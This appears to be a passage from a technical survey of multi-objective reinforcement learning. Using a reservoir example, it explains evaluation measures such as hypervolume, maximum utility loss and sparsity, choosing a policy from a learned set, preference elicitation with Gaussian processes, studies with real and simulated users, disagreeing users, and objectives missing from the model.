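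Changing units multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor if the reference point is rescaled with the values. If the point stays at (−1, −1), the ranking can change. Halving the unit of power, for example, turns A into (20, 0), B into (16, 5) and C into (8, 6), and the lead of 61 to 59 becomes a tie at 111. When scores are averaged over several tasks or environments, those with large numbers also dominate the average. Normalising fixes this, but the usual (0, 0) reference point can then hide missing extremes, as the perfect score for {B, C} shows.

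### Maximum utility loss

Maximum utility loss applies the earlier idea of regret to a whole set. It looks for the user who loses the most by having S instead of all the policies in Π:

MUL(S) = max over u in F of [max over π in Π of u(V(π)) − max over π in S of u(V(π))]

For linear utility, a theorem that Alegre and colleagues take from earlier work by Roijers reduces the search to the corner weights of S. Like the completeness proof for optimistic linear support, this relies on the convexity of the upper envelope. The set {B, C} has three corners to check:

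| Weight on power | Best possible utility | Utility from {B, C} | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The largest loss is 4, for a user who cares only about irrigation. The set {A, B, D} has a loss of 0 at every weight. The measure doesn't require a distribution over users, and it suits a designer who wants a guarantee that covers every user.

The measure still needs a class F of utility functions and a common scale. If F contains every increasing function with values from 0 to 1, any set that misses part of the Pareto front gets the worst possible score, so the measure can't distinguish a nearly complete set from a poor one. For example, one function in F is 1 if irrigation is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, and {B, C} loses the full 1 on it. Another is 1 if power is at least 4 and irrigation is at least 6, and 0 otherwise, and {A, B, D} loses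 the full 1 on that.

A limit on how fast utility can change makes the measure useful again. Hayes and colleagues point to the ε-metric, which is the smallest tolerance at which a set covers the Pareto front. It is 1 for {A, B, D}. For {B, C} it is 4, because C has 4 units less irrigation than D. If a user's utility function is increasing, and lowering all objectives by some amount reduces utility by at most L times that amount, the user loses at most L × ε.

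Both measures also require the optimal policies, which nobody knows in a large task. Hayes and colleagues suggest using the combined sets from all the compared algorithms as a substitute, but this can understate the loss. If one algorithm returned {B, C} and the other {B, D}, the combined set would lack A, so neither algorithm would appear to fail the user who cares only about power.

### Spacing and counting

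Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions. For each objective j, one sorts the values in the set and writes the i-th value as sⱼ(i). The score is then

Sp(S) = 1/(|S| − 1) · Σⱼ Σᵢ (sⱼ(i) − sⱼ(i + 1))²

For {A, B, D}, the squared gaps are 64 and 4 in power and 25 and 25 in irrigation, so the sparsity is 118/2 = 59. For {B, C}, it is (16 + 1)/1 = 17, and lower counts as better. The complete front {A, B, C, D} scores 26, worse than {B, C}. Finding the extremes widens the gaps, so an algorithm can improve its sparsity by missing the extremes. *LEMUR* warns that a front that has collapsed to a single solution also gets a low, seemingly good value, and advises reading sparsity only together with hypervolume.

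The number of policies in a set is also a poor measure of its quality. An algorithm can return hundreds of nearly identical policies, while three are enough for every user with a linear utility function in the reservoir problem. Tu and colleagues prove that adding a policy never lowers hypervolume or expected utility, so neither score falls when a set grows too large for a person to search.

The coverage ratio combines the share of returned policies that belong to the true coverage set with the share of the coverage set that the algorithm found. It doesn't measure how much utility a user loses when policies are missing. If the true coverage set is {A, B, D}, the sets {A, B} and {B, D} both score 0.8, but a user with a linear utility function can lose up to 5 with the first and up to 2 with the second.

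### What recent papers report

Hypervolume is still usually the main measure reported. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) treats it as the main measure and adds expected utility only for completeness. Hu and Luo report hypervolume and sparsity but no measure of utility. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* adds the number of undominated solutions and takes its reference points from a GitHub discussion. *PRISM* (2026) includes expected utility because hypervolume is hard to interpret. It also scores how well a set combines high average returns with low variation between runs, which the value vectors alone can't show.

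Papers that report expected utility usually assume that utility is linear. This is the default in *Performance indicators*, part of the widely used MORL-Baselines software library, although users can supply other utility functions.

When a network takes weights as input, a high hypervolume doesn't show whether its answer to a particular request is reliable, as *GraphAllocBench* (2026) points out. The earlier network that attached A and D to the wrong weights has the full hypervolume of {A, B, D}, but its expected utility falls from 7.75 to 3.34 if each user gets the policy the network actually runs for their weights. *C-MORL* (2024) therefore uses the results of running the network at each test weight.

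In recent experiments, the ranking of methods depended on the measure used. In the discrete-action tests by Kubo and colleagues, C-MORL had the best average rank on sparsity, 2.38, but tied for fourth out of six on hypervolume. Their own full method led on hypervolume and tied for third on sparsity. They treat sparsity as secondary because it measures the spacing of solutions, not dominance or utility.

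Teoh and colleagues found a reversal between two versions of hypervolume. On a simulated humanoid with varying body masses and joint damping, they compared CAPQL, which trains one network for all weights, with MORL/D SB, which maintains a population of policies. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Measure | CAPQL | MORL/D SB |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (tens of thousands) | 5.14 ± 0.79 | 4.86 ± 1.08 |
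| Expected linear utility (hundreds) | 1.26 ± 0.18 | 1.27 ± 0.26 |
| Normalised hypervolume, relative to the optimal front | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.44 ± 0.19 |

CAPQL leads on raw hypervolume, MORL/D SB leads on normalised hypervolume, and the two are practically equal on expected utility. The ranges overlap, so five runs aren't enough to establish which algorithm is better. But the same agents rank differently depending on the metric, so a paper that reported only the first row would name a different winner from one that reported only the third.

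## Choosing a policy once preferences are clearer

The agent can follow only one policy at a time, so someone has to choose one from the learned set. If the user's utility function has become explicit, the operator can score each policy and run the best one without further training, as in the earlier example with a changing power price. A non-linear function works the same way, except that under SER, a user who accepts lotteries should also compare mixtures of neighbouring policies. Under ESR, the operator applies the utility function to each of a policy's stored returns and averages the results, instead of applying it to the value vector.

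The operator then needs the policy itself, not just its scores. This is easy if the algorithm has stored a network for each policy. Pareto Q-learning instead stores value vectors, which are easy to compare, but recovering a policy from them takes a lot of computation, as *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) points out.

The same paper discusses steering, in which the agent responds to feedback by moving one step along the front. An operator who runs A and asks for more irrigation would get B, and would get D only after asking again. Small steps may feel more stable to the user, but a large change takes longer. Hayes and colleagues describe a related algorithm, Q-steering, in which the user names a target and the agent mixes its policies to bring the average reward as close to that target as possible. For a target of (5, 7), the agent would run B about 62% of the time and D otherwise, which gives about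 (4.9, 6.9). However, a mixture can match the target and still have lower utility than another policy. An even mixture of A and D hits a target of (5, 5) exactly, although B gives 3 more units of power and the same irrigation.

### Learning preferences from comparisons

The utility function often stays implicit, so a person has to choose a policy from the set. A set of 75 policies contains 2,775 pairs, and with ten objectives even one pair can be hard to judge. Preference elicitation reduces the work by having the person answer a few well-chosen questions.

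If utility is linear, two answers from the user are enough to choose a policy in the reservoir example. If the user prefers B to D, then 5 + 3w is greater than 10 − 10w, so w, the weight on power, is above 5/13. If the user also prefers B to A, w is below 5/7. B is the best policy for every weight between these two bounds, so the exact weight isn't needed.

The order of the questions affects how many the user has to answer. A user who prefers D to B needs no second question, because A is best only for weights above 5/7. If all weights are equally likely, starting with B against D takes 1.62 questions on average, and starting with B against A takes 1.71. Starting with A against D always takes two, because B could still be best after either answer. In a larger set with two objectives, each comparison of neighbouring policies can rule out half of the candidates, so seven answers are enough for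 100 policies.

This shortcut relies on linear utility. It can never lead to C, so it fails the user who needs 6 units of irrigation and refuses lotteries.

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) avoid this assumption in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every value vector and how uncertain each estimate is. The uncertainty is small near vectors that the user has judged and larger elsewhere. The method repeats three steps.

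First, the user compares options. The model assumes that the user perceives each utility with a random error, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The probability that they prefer v to v′ is then

P(v preferred) = Φ((u(v) − u(v′)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 1, this gives 50% for equal utilities, 76% for a difference of 1 and 98% for a difference of 3.

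Second, the program updates the model by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of utility functions that fit the answers. The result has no exact formula, so the program approximates it with a normal distribution.

Third, the program picks the next option to show, v, by its expected improvement:

EI(v) = E[max(0, u(v) − u\*)]

where u\* is the utility of the best option so far. Suppose u\* is 6. An option with an estimated utility of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is almost certainly worse, so its expected improvement is practically 0. An option with an estimate of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of about 0.4, so the program asks about that one. It considers only achievable options, because impossible ones could raise false hopes.

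Zintgraf and colleagues use two methods to build in the assumption that more is better. The model starts by guessing that utility is the unweighted average of the objectives, and the program adds comparisons without asking the user. In the reservoir example, it would record that B is better than (0, 0) and worse than (10, 10). Both additions helped in simulations with five objectives, but keeping the initial guess throughout eventually did worse than never using it. The best combination dropped the guess after five questions and kept adding the automatic comparisons.

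### Tests with simulated and real users

Zintgraf and colleagues compared four kinds of question over 100 simulated runs. In pairwise questions, the user compares the winner of the last round with a new option. In full ranking, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list. In the third kind, the user groups similar options, and in the fourth, the user ranks only the best few. Pairwise questions did worst, especially when answers were noisy, and full ranking was generally best. Each simulated utility function was a sum of increasing functions, one for each objective, so the test didn't include users who judge an option only by its worse result.

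In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 people chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. They had one minute with each of three kinds of question, in which they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of the other kinds. They reached similar utility with all three. Most preferred ranking, although more of them felt that the program understood them when it asked pairwise questions. The participants were playing a person whose preferences the researchers had described, so the study compared the kinds of question but did not test whether people can discover their own preferences this way.

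Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the program for a real decision. The researchers had simulated 256 traffic control settings for one of the city's busiest areas and evaluated them on 11 objectives, which left 75 undominated settings. The experts stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, and after 8 and 12 ranking questions. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different ones with pairwise questions. Both found the program useful and preferred ranking. This is evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show whether the method finds the best policy, because there were only two experts and their true utility wasn't recorded.

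### Asking during training

If the user is available during training, the agent can avoid learning policies the user would never choose. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) describes an algorithm that first trains a few policies with evenly spread weights. In each later round, the user compares two policies, and the algorithm updates a Gaussian process with the answer and shifts the training weights towards the policies it predicts the user will like. It reserves a fifth of the policies for random exploration.

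In preliminary experiments, asking the user questions from the start of training didn't work, because early policies are far from the front and can mislead the user. Suppose B gives only (3, 4) halfway through training, while D already gives (0, 9). A user with equal weights would prefer D, 4.5 to 3.5, and the search would move away from B even though B is the better policy once training is complete. In the main robot experiments, the first questions therefore come after 400,000 of the 8 million training steps.

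The simulated users in these experiments each valued one objective above all others, and the score was the distance from an ideal result on that objective. For a simulated humanoid, the distance was 2.36, compared with 3.80 and 4.72 for two methods that search the whole front. On easier tasks, the best policies were about equally close. Asking 10 questions instead of 20 sharply reduced performance on some tasks, while asking 40 brought no significant gain. Users who want a compromise would be a better test, because an engineer could serve a user who cares about one objective with ordinary single-reward training.

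The 2026 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds a simulated four-legged robot, for which the method found a more natural, dog-like running gait. The final policies still suit only one person's current preferences.

Hayes and colleagues describe two algorithms for the simpler case in which actions don't affect later states. Both learn about the environment and the user at the same time, and choose questions based on how uncertain their estimates of the user's utility are. One assumes a linear utility function, while the other works for any continuous one.

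Comparisons can also replace the reward functions. Mu and colleagues show a teacher two short pieces of behaviour together with a weight vector, and ask which is better under those weights. The program estimates a reward for each objective from the answers. Agents trained on these estimates performed about as well as agents trained on the true rewards in benchmark tasks, and better in an energy management task and a driving task. But the questions are hard to answer, because a teacher has to judge what would be better if, for example, power counted for 60%, regardless of their own preferences. Earlier examples showed how hard such weights are to interpret.

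### Inferring preferences from past behaviour

If a user has no time for questions, records of past decisions may be available instead. If the reservoir's logs show average results of (8, 5), and the operator had linear utility and chose well, then w lies between 5/13 and 5/7, the same range we got from the two answers. Logs that show (4, 6) fit no linear utility function if the operator knew about B and D, but they fit a requirement of 6 units of irrigation. They could also come from an operator who had never discovered B.

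Past behaviour reflects what people knew and were allowed to do, as well as what they wanted, so the effects of an old contract or a broken turbine can be mistaken for a preference.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts from limited sets of demonstrations by two experts whose rewards and preferences are unknown. The method produces a range of policies, including compromises between the two experts. In the reservoir example, it might start from records of one operator who ran policy A and another who ran policy D, and look for policies such as B.

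Rewards estimated from demonstrations can be unreliable once the agent behaves differently from the demonstrators. *LEMUR* reports this problem in MORAL, an earlier method that estimates rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed. MORAL's results on a simulated hopping robot peaked midway through training and then declined. Asking new questions about the agent's current behaviour can correct such errors.

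### Unreliable answers

People sometimes give the wrong answer, especially when two options are almost equally good. Suppose the true weight on power is 0.45, so that B has a utility of 6.35 and D has 5.5. With σ = 1, the user picks D by mistake about 27% of the time. After such a mistake, a program that treats every answer as certain would permanently rule out B. The loss is only 0.85, however. A user with a weight of 0.9 would lose much more but almost never makes this mistake.

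A Gaussian process can treat an answer as uncertain evidence. Zintgraf and colleagues kept both answers when a user contradicted themselves, and found no significant difference from deleting them. *LEMUR* performed reasonably well on a simulated running robot when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the answers at random. But its standard setup uses 3,900 answers per teacher, so random errors have more chance to cancel out than in a conversation of 20 questions.

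Errors that are always in the same direction don't cancel out, however many questions the user answers. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique et al., 2026) included short-sighted simulated teachers and still reports policies that are both efficient and impartial. *LEMUR* tested the same method on four other tasks, with two teachers who disagreed, and the method made no progress on three of them. The method's success may depend heavily on the task or on the kind of disagreement.

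### Users who disagree

Suppose three council members put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on power, so their favourite policies are D, B and A. B beats either of the others by two votes to one, which makes it a natural compromise. With two objectives and linear utility, some policy always wins or ties every two-way vote, because moving further from a member's favourite in either direction never makes that member better off.

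With three objectives, majority voting can produce a cycle. For example, suppose three policies have value vectors (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), and three council members each care about a different objective. The first policy beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The council then needs another way to choose, such as negotiation. Hayes and colleagues suggest negotiating over the policies on the Lorenz front, which excludes needlessly unequal results.

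Fitting one utility function to everyone's answers can also hide disagreement. *LEMUR* instead estimates a separate reward for each teacher and trains six policies that weight the teachers differently. In four simulated tasks with two teachers, it came closest to the results of an agent that knew the true rewards, while a single agent trained on the pooled answers made no progress.

The scoring used the result of the policy that suited each teacher best, so a single compromise policy could hardly compete with a set of six. The method of Mu and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also trained six policies. *LEMUR* had a clearly higher hypervolume on the hopping robot task (3.67 million versus 2.27 million), but the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three tasks.

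In a small test with people, two of the paper's authors each gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes. One preferred fast running and the other calm movement, and the agent learned a policy that balanced the two. They knew the method well, so other users might find the questions harder. Even if a set of policies included the best one for each person, someone would still have to choose which to run, because the agent can't follow both at once.

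### Wrong values and missing objectives

A user can answer every question correctly and still get a bad policy if the value vectors are wrong. Suppose the agent overestimates C's result as (5, 8.5). At equal weights, C's estimated utility is 6.75, which beats B's 6.5, but the user gets only 5. Choosing the highest score tends to favor overestimated policies. If every entry is within δ of its true value, a user with linear utility loses at most 2δ. The operator can reduce δ by running the few leading policies many more times before making the final choice.

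Accurate values can also leave out something the user cares about. Two release schedules might both give (8, 5), but one keeps the lake level steady while the other nearly empties the lake every August. A coverage set needs only one of these schedules, and it may contain the one the ferry company likes less. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) therefore looks for pairs of policies that are close in value but very different in behaviour, and flags them for a person to inspect. *TREX* (2026) links trade-offs between objectives to patterns in the agent's behaviour, because users typically see only the objective values when they choose.

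Showing behaviour helps only if the model can learn from the user's reaction. In Li and Guo's 2024 version, estimated utility depends only on the value vector, so the model can't represent a preference between two schedules that both give (8, 5). A model that assumes more is better can also miss a real preference: if the user repeatedly prefers E to B because E keeps the lake full, it treats the answers as noise. *Adaptive Alignment* suggests that such feedback can instead reveal objectives missing from the MOMDP. A designer who sees the same apparent mistake several times should ask the user for the reason.

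The usual response is to add the missing objective and train again, as in the earlier case of pollution near a school. Measuring the new objective for the existing policies takes little work, so it can be done first, and one of them may be good enough. But the best policy may no longer be in the set. Suppose the ferry can run for 12 months a year under E and for at most 7 under the others. With ferry service as a third objective, no policy dominates E, and E is the best choice for a user who cares enough about the ferry. An operator who kept only A, B, C and D would have to train the agent again to recover E.
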